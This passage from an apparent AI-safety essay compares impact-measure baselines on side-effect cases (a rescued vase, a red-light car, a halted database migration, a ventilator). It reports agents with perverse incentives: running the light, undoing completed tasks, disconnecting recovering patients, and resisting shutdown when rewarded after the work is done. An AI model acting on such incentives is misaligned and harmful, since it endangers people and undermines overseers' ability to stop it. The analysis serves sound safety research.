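| *Plan 1:* drives on and hits the pedestrian | 0 | 10 |
| *Plan 1:* continues to B | 0 | 10 |
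| *Plan 2:* brakes at the light | 0 | 0 |
| *Plan 2:* accelerates after she has crossed | 0 | 0 |
| *Plan 2:* continues to B | 0 | 0 |
| **Total if it runs the light** | **10** | **20** |
| **Total if it stops** | **10** | **0** |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 10 for accelerating. The car would then hit the pedestrian if the agent did nothing more, whereas she would have crossed safely if the car had stayed parked. At the next step, the comparison starts from a moving car. Doing nothing would now lead to the same collision, so hitting her is no longer a deviation and adds no penalty. Braking and running the light therefore carry the same total penalty, and running the light gets the agent to B sooner. If the penalty covered all changes, braking would add another 10, because it would save someone who would have died if the agent had done nothing.

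The inaction baseline compares every state with a world in which the car never left A. The pedestrian is unharmed in that world, so the agent is penalized from the moment it hits her, and it can avoid the penalty by braking.

Giving the penalty more weight does not fix the stepwise baseline. With a low weight the agent runs the light, and with a high enough weight it never leaves A, but no weight makes it set off and then stop. A better deviation measure doesn't help either. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, commented that the agent needs to distinguish killing a pedestrian, which is bad, from making a pigeon fly off the road, which is fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure should make that distinction. But even if the measure counted the pedestrian's death as a deviation of a million, both plans would still receive the same penalty.

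Krakovna concludes that there is a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding incentives to offset. The stepwise baseline makes a fresh comparison at each step, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back, but it also has no reason to brake. The inaction baseline still counts the agent's earlier actions, so the agent has a reason to shut the door but also a reason to break the vase. The starting-state baseline avoids this trade-off, but it makes the agent interfere with other people's activities.

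### Which effects should an agent undo?

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider offsetting desirable when it reverses something the agent did only as a step towards its task, such as opening a door. They consider it undesirable when it reverses a consequence of completing the task, such as a vase being safe.

They suggest building this distinction into the baseline with a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would not be allowed to interfere with anything caused by reaching its goal, but it could offset everything else. This gives the right answer in all four cases. The agent must leave the vase safe and the death rate lower because both result from the completed task, but it may offset the open door and the danger to the pedestrian, which do not.

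Yudkowsky's page describes cases that this rule would get wrong. In one, an AI told to paint every car pink does so with microscopic machines that keep copying themselves afterward. In another, an AI shuts down a nuclear power plant and the shutdown releases radioactivity. Both harms follow from the completed task, so a rule that protects all such consequences would forbid the AI to prevent them.

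Arbital considers a narrower exemption, for consequences shared by nearly every way of doing the task. It would excuse the owner noticing that a car has been painted pink, but not the creation of self-copying machines, which very few ways of painting a car involve. The nuclear plant is a problem for this rule too. If most ways of shutting it down released some radioactivity, the rule would excuse a typical release, even though people would want the AI to release as little as possible.

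An agent therefore seems to need some information, though perhaps only a little, about which results people want. Arbital suggests that people could approve a short list of consequences, such as patients feeling healthier and the population growing, and have the AI minimise all others. An impact measure could also rank a plan's remaining effects by size, so that the AI asks its operators about the largest first.

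### Proposed repairs

One way to prevent bad offsetting while keeping the inaction baseline is to reward the agent for as long as the task stays done. Krakovna and colleagues think it is reasonable to rely on the task reward for this, because it is supposed to describe what the agent should achieve, even if it cannot list everything the agent should avoid.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore real damage. Suppose the good effects of a cure add 100 points to the penalty at every step. The reward has to exceed 100 points per step, or the agent will do better by undoing the cure. If designers set it at 150, an agent that could find a cure only by causing another 40 points of damage per step would go ahead. Second, many tasks have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns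 points gradually as it works. Third, an agent that keeps earning rewards after its work is done has a reason to resist being switched off.

The reward would also have to cover every benefit worth keeping, which is the difficulty Filan raised with Krakovna. Rewarding the AI for as long as cancer stays cured would not stop it from killing other people, because their deaths would not undo the cure.

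Krakovna also suggests resetting the baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. The new baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since that reward. The agent that rescues the vase earns its reward, and the safe vase becomes part of the baseline. The agent that opens the door earns nothing until it reaches the shop, so the open door still counts against it, which gives it a reason to shut the door. Similarly, the driver earns nothing until reaching B and so has a reason to brake.

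This works only if rewards are rare and come at the end of a task. Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn. If the driver earned a point for every metre, the baseline would reset at every metre, and by the time the car reached the light, the driver would again treat hitting the pedestrian as the default.

Resetting can also hide harm that happens after the reward. Krakovna therefore adds a forecast at each reset, so that the agent is penalized in advance for delayed effects. But in the cancer case, that forecast would count the lives the cure will save. Before delivering the cure, the AI could reduce the penalty by arranging for other people to die later.

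Naiff and Goel propose a third repair, a compromise that compares whole plans of fixed length with doing nothing. It extends their *future-inaction baseline*, another name for the stepwise baseline with forecasts. If one plan covers both opening and shutting the door, the agent can avoid the penalty by shutting it.

The difficulty is choosing how long the plan should be. If it ends just after the agent opens the door, the open door becomes part of the next baseline. The vase case calls for a short plan, because one long enough to include both the rescue and the return gives the agent a reason to put the vase back. Naiff and Goel accept some unwanted offsetting within a plan, but the plan also has to be long enough to include delayed harm. The repair also does not solve the problem of the car on a winding road.

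| Method | Leaves the rescued vase alone? | Shuts the door? | Stops at the light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise baseline with forecasts | Yes | No | No |
| Inaction baseline, with reward while the task stays done | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction baseline, reset after each reward | Yes | Yes, if the only reward is at the shop | Yes, if the only reward is at B |
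| Plans of fixed length | Only if the plan ends before the vase could break again | Only if the plan includes shutting the door | Only if the plan includes the crossing |

Commenters on Krakovna's post discussed two other ideas. The first was to compare each result with the current state, in which the pedestrian is alive and the car is moving. Turner, who helped develop the stepwise baseline, replied that this would give an agent a strong incentive to avoid being shut down, because that would be a large change from its running state. The second idea, Turner's own, was to train a simpler agent to behave normally and use its behaviour in place of a no-op. A simple driver that stops at red lights would make stopping the default, but designers would first have to train it to stop.

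### Inconsistency over time

Armstrong also commented that the red-light case shows that the stepwise penalty is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that an agent would accept a loss now to restrict what it can do later. A person who hides his own cigarettes is inconsistent in this way.

The red-light case does not show this. The driver's preference for running the light is dangerous but consistent, since the driver has it both before setting off and on reaching the light.

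Another example supports the charge. Suppose a robot crosses a room to press a blue button and is penalised for any change in how soon it could press a red one. Every step towards or away from the red button adds to the penalty. If the robot could first disable its ability to turn towards the red button until the walk was over, walking would no longer change how soon it could press that button. The robot would therefore accept a single penalty for ruling out a turn it never intended to make, because it would then incur none for the walk.

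The same thing can happen with the starting-state and inaction baselines, so the stepwise baseline is not the source of the problem. Armstrong later traced the problem to deviation measures that depend on what the agent itself can do, such as relative reachability and attainable utility. An agent can change such a measure by changing its own abilities.

A natural repair for the red-light case can also make the agent inconsistent. Lindner and colleagues object to forecasts in which the agent acts once and then does nothing, because an agent that jumps cannot then plan its landing. They suggest forecasting what the agent would really do next. A driver that planned to brake would then receive no penalty for accelerating, while one that planned to run the light would receive a penalty of 10, so before setting off the agent would plan to brake. But if it reconsidered at the light, the stepwise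 baseline would again treat the collision as the default. Running the light would then carry no penalty, so the agent would have no reason to keep the plan that let it avoid the penalty for accelerating.

### What developers tell agents about stopping midway

Developers of language-model agents mostly rely on written guidance instead of a penalty formula. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models advises Claude to raise doubts before taking on a task rather than abandon it partway, on the grounds that an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. It compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation she has doubts about instead of stopping halfway through.

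Surgery is a good comparison because the patient is most vulnerable in the middle of an operation. By contrast, doctors who stop a trial of intensive care after a week have put the patient through an unpleasant week but have not left her with an open wound. The advice therefore gives little reason against starting something to learn from it, provided that stopping is safe.

The advice is also harder to follow when doubts arise late. Agents often discover a reason to stop only by doing the work, as when a surgeon opens a patient and finds that a tumour has spread too far to remove. She closes the wound rather than completing the planned operation or walking away. An agent can similarly continue to the nearest safe stopping point and raise its doubts there.

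OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, focuses more on interruptions from outside. It requires an agent and its user to agree on a scope for the work, including which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must ask for approval. Every scope must have a shutdown timer. When it expires, the agent stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. An agent that delegates work must make sure its sub-agents also obey requests to stop.

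The document also tells agents to prefer steps that are easy to reverse, especially ones they can reverse without the user's help. If a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails, for example, it should offer to archive them instead. Before an irreversible step, the agent should prepare for being interrupted by a crash or a request to stop. It can back up the data, do a trial run, and keep a record of what it has done and how to reverse it. OpenAI introduced these principles in September 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no changes to them in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates.

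The two companies' guidance is compatible because Anthropic's advice concerns an agent's own decision to stop, while OpenAI's rules concern someone else's. But an agent could use the point that stopping halfway can be harmful to justify finishing despite an instruction to stop. OpenAI's rules prevent this by forbidding an agent to go beyond the agreed scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. As a result, the timer may run out when five more minutes of work would have left everything in order. The agent can reduce that risk by checking, before it starts, whether it has time to reach a safe stopping point.

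### A database migration halted halfway

Suppose a shop asks an agent to move a million customer accounts from an old database to a new one. The agent copies each account to the new database and deletes it from the old one, at 10,000 accounts a minute. After an hour, somebody stops it. The shop's website can use either database, but not both at once.

| State | Customers who can log in through the old database | Customers who can log in through the new database |
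|---|---|---|
| Not started | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Stopped after an hour | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Finished | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Every customer can log in if the agent never starts or if it finishes. In between, at least 400,000 customers are locked out, whichever database the shop uses. The partial state is worse than either end because the website can use the accounts only when they are all in one place. In many other tasks, partial work is still useful. If an agent stops after translating 60 of 100 independent letters, its user has 60 useful translations.

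Abandoning the migration is the worst choice, because customers would stay locked out until somebody else repaired it. Finishing it would take 40 minutes and undoing it 60. If both databases are equally good, the agent should recommend finishing once it has moved more than half the accounts, and undoing before that.

The reason for stopping can change this answer. If the agent merely ran out of time, the shop should give it another 40 minutes. But suppose somebody notices the agent is losing the phone number from one account in 100. It has already damaged about 6,000 accounts, and finishing would damage another 4,000. Moving the accounts back would prevent further damage, but would not recover the lost numbers unless the agent had made a backup.

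Some effects cannot be reversed even with a backup. If the agent emailed each customer after moving their account, it has told 600,000 people to use a new login page. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls actions like this *compensable*. They have no exact inverse, but a further action, such as a second email, can leave the world in an acceptable state. The paper also proposes a *reversibility ratio* between 0 and 1, which designers can calculate before the agent starts because it depends on the tools available for the task. But a ratio based only on the tools would not show when the agent uses an irreversible one, which matters a great deal in a migration.

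The agent could have avoided most of the danger by first copying all million accounts, then switching the website to the new database, and deleting the old accounts a week later. If someone stopped it during the copying, every customer could still log in through the old database, and the shop would have lost only some time. An agent with 90 minutes left on its shutdown timer could safely begin this 100-minute copy, but should not begin the version that deletes accounts as it goes.

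Even with the safer sequence, undoing becomes harder after the switch. New customer orders exist only in the new database, so returning to the old one would lose them unless somebody copied them back. The agent should therefore raise any remaining doubts just before the switch, when it has learned all it can from the copying and can still stop easily.

Database engineers have a more general solution, the *transaction*, which is a group of changes that take effect either all together or not at all. If something interrupts a transaction, the database discards the partial changes, so stopping also means undoing. But a transaction cannot undo effects outside the database, such as a sent email. Engineers also often split a large migration into many smaller transactions, which brings back the problem of stopping between them.

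### Rolling agents back and interrupting them

Several research teams are building similar protection for AI agents, usually by saving a *checkpoint*, a record of the agent's state that it can return to later. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that returning an agent to a checkpoint does not directly restore anything outside the agent system, such as remote databases, payment systems and mailboxes. In the migration, an agent restored to its state from an hour earlier would have no record of having moved any accounts. It might start again from the first account, find it missing from the old database and treat this as an error.

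*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and working environment together, so that the two still match. It also keeps a memory of the earlier attempt, so the agent may avoid repeating the mistake. This would suit a migration that the agent was rehearsing on a copy of the data, but it would not help with the 600,000 emails.

Agents also have trouble when a user interrupts them. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents based on six language models on long web-browsing tasks in which their actions had lasting effects. It compared uninterrupted runs of the tasks with runs in which the user added to the request, revised it or retracted part of it partway through. Even capable agents often continued on outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile what they had already done with what the user now wanted.

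Retractions are the closest of these interruptions to an order to stop. An agent that receives one has to work out which of its past actions were for the part of the task the user no longer wants, and whether to reverse them. If the shop's owner called off the migration after an hour, an agent that only stopped would follow the instruction but leave at least 400,000 customers locked out. It should stop moving accounts, tell the owner how many it has moved, and ask whether to move them back.

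## What each view implies for an agent's baseline

If a hospital put an AI agent in charge of a ventilator and trained it with an impact measure, the measure's baseline would determine how the agent treats withholding and withdrawing ventilation. This comparison is original analysis, not a result from the medical literature or the research on impact measures.

### One patient and four penalties

Suppose a patient will die within an hour unless the agent connects her to a ventilator, which will keep her alive for as long as it runs. A week later, the agent can disconnect her. If it does, she will die within an hour. The agent makes one choice each morning. The penalty that evening is 1 if her state (alive or dead) differs from the baseline, and 0 otherwise. For the stepwise baseline, the agent compares two inaction rollouts, which predict her state that evening if the agent does nothing further.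 One starts from its chosen action and the other from a no-op.

In one version of the ventilator case, the machine runs until somebody switches it off. In the other, it stops each morning unless the agent renews it, so the agent can withdraw treatment by doing nothing.

| Baseline | Withhold | Withdraw | Connect | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction from the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
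| Stepwise, machine runs on by itself | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise, machine must be renewed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The patient was alive when the agent began, so her death differs from the starting-state baseline whether the agent withholds treatment or withdraws it. Her death matches the inaction baseline in both cases, because an agent that did nothing would never have started treatment and she would have died.

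Under the stepwise baseline, withholding is a no-op, so the two forecasts are identical and the penalty is 0. The penalty for withdrawing depends on the machine. If it keeps running by itself, a no-op would leave her alive that evening, so the penalty for switching it off is 1. If it needs renewing, withdrawing is also a no-op and the penalty is 0.

The pattern does not depend on the crude measure. Undiscounted relative reachability can be used instead, with a penalty on all changes and only two states, alive and dead. Each 1 in the table then becomes ½, because a living patient can still end up in either state but a dead patient can only stay dead.

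Only the stepwise baseline with a self-running machine penalises withholding and withdrawing differently. In the other cases the penalties are equal, but that does not guarantee good conduct, because the agent never chooses between the two. On the first morning it chooses between withholding and connecting, and a week later between withdrawing and continuing. With the starting-state baseline, the penalty favours connecting the patient and keeping her on the machine, even if she is suffering and wants it to stop. With the inaction baseline, it favours never connecting her, and disconnecting her if she is already connected. With the stepwise baseline and a self-running machine, it favours leaving things as they are on both mornings, as a doctor with status quo bias would.

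The inaction baseline is most dangerous for a patient who is recovering, because the longer she would live, the more penalties the agent avoids by ending her treatment. Suppose she needs three more days on the ventilator and will then live for 20 years. Each day she is alive differs from the baseline, so an agent that keeps running throughout incurs about 7,300 daily penalties, which it can avoid by disconnecting her now. If she were going to die tomorrow anyway, disconnecting her would avoid only one.

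### Penalising only losses

Suppose the penalty applies only when the patient is dead and the baseline has her alive. Connecting and continuing then incur no penalty in any row, while the entries for withholding and withdrawing stay the same. Every entry in the inaction baseline's row is now 0, so under that baseline the agent no longer gains by disconnecting a recovering patient, but it doesn't lose anything either. A tiny reward for saving electricity would be enough to make it disconnect her.

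Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), define harm in a similar one-sided way, as the amount by which a person would have been better off if the agent had taken a *default action*. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive with either. If the default action is no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody, but the second harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have lived without it.

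Counting losses separately therefore captures something that survival rates miss, but it still requires choosing what to compare with. *Counterfactual harm* leaves the default action to whoever asks the question. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which subtracts a multiple of the harm rate from the outcome, lets designers specify a reference action or take it from a baseline policy.

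### What counts as doing nothing

The two ventilators can keep a patient alive equally well, and she dies of the same disease when either stops, but the penalty for withdrawing is 1 with one machine and 0 with the other. An engineer could change the penalty by rewriting the software so that the ventilator needs a daily signal from the agent. The Israeli committee that proposed ventilator timers wanted such a change for moral reasons, but an agent might seek it only to reduce its penalty. If the agent expects to stop treatment after a week, it receives a penalty of 1 for connecting a self-running machine and another 1 for stopping it, but only the penalty for connecting if the machine is on a weekly timer.

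The inaction baseline also depends on when the agent's history begins, which has nothing to do with the patient. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, doing nothing from the start can be unsafe. On the ward, suppose the hospital installs a new agent on the fourth day, when the patient is already on a self-running ventilator. If the new agent had done nothing, she would still be alive, so it receives a penalty of 1 for withdrawing now, whereas the old agent would have received a penalty of 0 for doing the same thing.

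Designers can settle such questions by stipulating an answer. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of agents' actions, compares each action with a null action or one that a contract identifies as the no-op. An action has a side effect if it changes the outlook for something the contract lists, such as a database or a payment ledger, and the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse the change within agreed limits of time and cost. A hospital could likewise define "doing nothing" as continuing the current treatment or as letting it lapse. To choose between these definitions, the hospital would need a view about withdrawing treatment, and the four views from medical ethics require different things.

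### Equivalence needs a judgement of outcomes

Three of the four rows give withholding and withdrawing the same penalty, as a defender of equivalence would want. But the penalty differs among those rows, and none of them takes account of whether treatment is in the patient's interests, which is what the defenders think matters. Lindner and colleagues describe the same gap in a chemical plant, where an agent penalized for the mass of waste it releases may choose a reaction with a small amount of toxic waste over one with a larger amount of harmless waste. Counting deaths without asking what continued life would be like for the patient is a similar mistake.

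Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a definition that suits the equivalence view better. They rate outcomes from 0 to 1 and set a *default utility*, a level below which an outcome can count as harm. An act harms someone if it leaves her below that level and causes a worse outcome for her than an alternative act would have. (Their full definition also covers cases with several possible causes.)

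Suppose the default is 0.5, the patient's death rates 0.3, and her likely future on the ventilator rates 0.7. Withholding the ventilator and withdrawing it both harm her. If her likely future rates only 0.1, neither does, because the alternative is worse, and connecting her or continuing ventilation harms her instead. The verdict depends on her prospects, not on whether the machine is already running. Someone still has to supply the ratings, and Beckers and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the default. They interpret disputes over whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain as disagreements of this kind.

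### Stronger reasons for stopping need a record of claims

Some people think stopping is worse because it is an intervention. The stepwise baseline with a penalty only on losses comes close to this view. It gives a penalty of 1 for switching off a self-running machine, and no penalty for connecting, letting a timer run out, or leaving the machine off after it stops by accident, which is a no-op. Israel's Dying Patient Act makes much the same distinctions for a patient who does not want her life prolonged, although the formula does not take her wishes into account.

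McGee and Carter raise a different objection, which no baseline in the table accounts for. They think a patient who has won the last ventilator in a fair toss has a claim to it even before anyone connects her. The baselines all describe the physical world, and a fair toss changes nothing there that the penalty would measure.

The default action can reflect what someone has a claim to. *Counterfactual harm* gives the example of Bob, who has no golf clubs. If Alice decides not to give him hers, she does him no harm, because the default is that he gets none. If she is a shop clerk and he has already paid for a set, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. A doctor's duty can set the default in the same way. In the example with two treatments, the safer one saves 30% of patients who would otherwise die. If guidelines require a doctor to give it and she gives nothing,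 the expected harm is 0.3. If a passer-by with no duty of care gives nothing, the harm is 0, because the default is not to treat.

For the patient who won the toss, the default would be that she gets the ventilator, so the agent would incur a penalty of 1 for either withholding or withdrawing it. If a patient was connected only because a clerk mixed up two names, the default would be that she does not have it, and the penalty for withdrawing it would be 0. The agent would need a record of who was promised what and whether the allocation was fair.

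Custom can change the default too. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where his income depends on tips, but not in European countries where tips aren't expected. If families at a hospital take the start of ventilation as a promise to continue it, the record would have to include that promise.

Beckers and colleagues object to using a default action as the baseline because an agent that takes the default can never count as doing harm, even if the default is to follow medical guidelines and a doctor who does so gives a patient a drug that causes a terrible allergic reaction. *Counterfactual harm* answers that we can compare with no treatment instead when asking whether the drug itself was harmful. But an agent in training has only the baseline its designers gave it. If that baseline is "continue", the agent can prolong a painful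 and useless treatment without penalty.

### A trial needs the value of learning

Doctors who favour trials of treatment want an agent that will start when the prognosis is uncertain and stop if the treatment fails. Suppose that 30% of patients will be breathing for themselves after a week and the rest will not improve. If the agent uses the stepwise baseline, the machine runs by itself and all changes are penalised, then connecting a patient adds a penalty of 1 and stopping after a failed trial adds another 1. The average penalty for a trial is 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.7, compared with 1 for starting but leaving patients on the machine when the trial fails, and 0 for never starting.

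Penalising only losses removes the penalty for starting but keeps the one for stopping, so a trial incurs an average penalty of 0.7, while starting and never stopping incurs none. The penalty then gives the agent no reason to avoid starting a trial, but a good reason never to end it. In the earlier example of a trial of intensive care, starting treatment and never stopping it did worse than never treating anyone.

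No choice of baseline fixes this, because the forecasts cover only the case where the agent does nothing after its present action. A trial is worthwhile because the agent will act differently depending on what it learns. Designers would have to include that value in the task reward, by rewarding recoveries and penalizing useless treatment, and let the agent plan its later choice. A weekly timer would help by removing the penalty for stopping, but the agent would still need a reason to renew treatment for patients who were improving slowly.

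### McMahan's view needs a record of who did what

McMahan's rule depends on who provided the aid, whether it is already working, and whether it still needs the provider's contribution. The inaction baseline partly captures the first condition. An agent that connected the patient can disconnect her without penalty, since she would have died without the agent. An intruder's robot that had never helped her would receive a penalty of 1 for disconnecting her, since she would have lived without the robot. The stepwise baseline partly captures the last condition, because it distinguishes a machine that keeps running on its own from one that needs renewing.

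Designers cannot get McMahan's verdicts by combining the two penalties. In one case, a doctor switches off a self-running ventilator she provided. In another, a worker unseals a poisonous pipe he had sealed a year before. Both victims would have died if the agent had never done anything, and would have lived if the agent had done nothing at the last step. Both acts therefore score 0 under the inaction baseline and 1 under the stepwise baseline. McMahan judges that the doctor lets her patient die and that the worker kills, but a formula that uses only these two scores must treat the cases alike.

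For McMahan, the difference is that the ventilator continues to use the hospital's resources. An agent would therefore need a log of who provided each form of aid, on whose behalf, and what resources the provider uses to keep it going. The verdict would then stay the same when the hospital replaces its software, provided the new agent inherits the log.

### The sushi belt and the vase

The same information applies to the two test cases for AI agents. In one, an agent may take a diner's dish off a conveyor belt, and in the other, it may put a rescued vase back on one.

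| View | The diner's dish | The rescued vase |
|---|---|---|
| No difference in itself | Taking it is as bad as never serving it, if the diner ends up equally hungry | Putting it back is as bad as never rescuing it |
| Stopping needs stronger reasons | If he has ordered it, he has a claim to it | If the owner asked for the rescue, she has a claim that it stays safe |
| Not starting can be worse | The agent might hold it briefly to check for an allergy, but has no reason to keep it | Rescue it first, since the owner can decide later what to do with it |
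| It depends on who started the process | The restaurant started the belt, so taking the dish is interference | The rescue is finished, so putting the vase back breaks it |

On all four views, an ordinary agent should leave the dish on the belt and the vase off it, as the agents did under the stepwise baseline. Passing these tests therefore shows little about how an agent would treat a patient. Even on the equivalence view, an agent has no excuse for putting the vase back. Doing so would be no worse than leaving the vase to break, but the agent's task was to rescue it.

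A harder test would have one safe shelf and two vases. The agent has put the first vase on the shelf when a more valuable one comes down the belt. A defender of equivalence would choose as if both had arrived together, and save the second. Someone who believes in prior claims would ask whether the first owner had reserved the shelf. On McMahan's view, it matters whether the vase on the shelf is safe for good, like the sealed pipe, or still relies on something the shelf's owner provides, like a patient on a ventilator. With the stepwise baseline and a penalty on all changes, the agent is penalized twice for swapping the vases, once for the vase it breaks and once for the vase it saves, so it leaves the first vase on the shelf unless the reward for the second is large enough.

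### Where the analogy fails

Unlike a vase, a patient can refuse treatment. But in the ventilator table, switching off the machine has the same penalty whether the patient requested it or it was done against her will, because she is dead either way. A single rule about requests would not be enough either. If designers followed Wilkinson and colleagues in making an exception for patients who would accept withholding treatment but not withdrawing it, the right penalty could differ between two patients with the same disease and the same machine. Compensation may settle the claims of the vase's owner, but nobody can compensate a patient for her death.

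A large enough reward can also outweigh a penalty, whereas the equivalence thesis is about what is permissible. Suppose the weighted penalty is 10 points and the hospital rewards the agent with 50 points for freeing a bed. The agent then gains 40 points by withdrawing treatment from a patient who wants it, however wrong that is. Equal penalties for withholding and withdrawing mean only that the agent loses the same number of points for each.

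The deepest mismatch is over what a baseline is for. Commenting on the blog post about the car at the red light, Adam Shimi asked whether an impact measure should assign a value to the baseline. He suggested that the default is sometimes what ought to happen, but that it can also be a pedestrian's death. Krakovna, who posts as Vika, replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them. Specifying what should happen would usually require people to give information about each particular environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

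Shimi argued that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from not killing someone by doing nothing. Krakovna answered that impact measures ignore such judgements. She compared doing nothing to never having deployed the agent, in which case the agent is not responsible if someone dies in the meantime. She suspected that part of the intuition came from the word "killing", and asked whether the question would still stand if Shimi avoided it.

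Her answer is persuasive for an agent that happens to be nearby, such as one crossing a restaurant, but less so for an agent with a duty. If the hospital had never deployed its agent, it would have put a nurse in charge of the ventilator, and the nurse would have connected the patient. Compared with that world, an agent that withholds treatment has made a difference, so its penalty is 1 instead of 0. Lindner and colleagues note that never deploying an agent differs slightly from deploying one that does nothing, because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. On a ward, the difference between the two can determine whether a patient lives.

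Researchers also disagree about whether a baseline should be free of value judgements. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) hold that it need not be a safe course of action, and they leave open how to choose a baseline. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy. For a ventilator, that would mean deciding whether it is safer to continue or to stop.

Another option is to rely on a person's judgement. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* separates baselines for measuring an agent's impact from reference values for judging how well it performs. It describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to use, as the reference value, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. For the ventilator, that would mean comparing the agent with one that left every decision to the doctor. Her judgement could take into account the patient's wishes, any promises to the family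 and what the week of treatment had revealed, but it would also reflect any withdrawal aversion she had.
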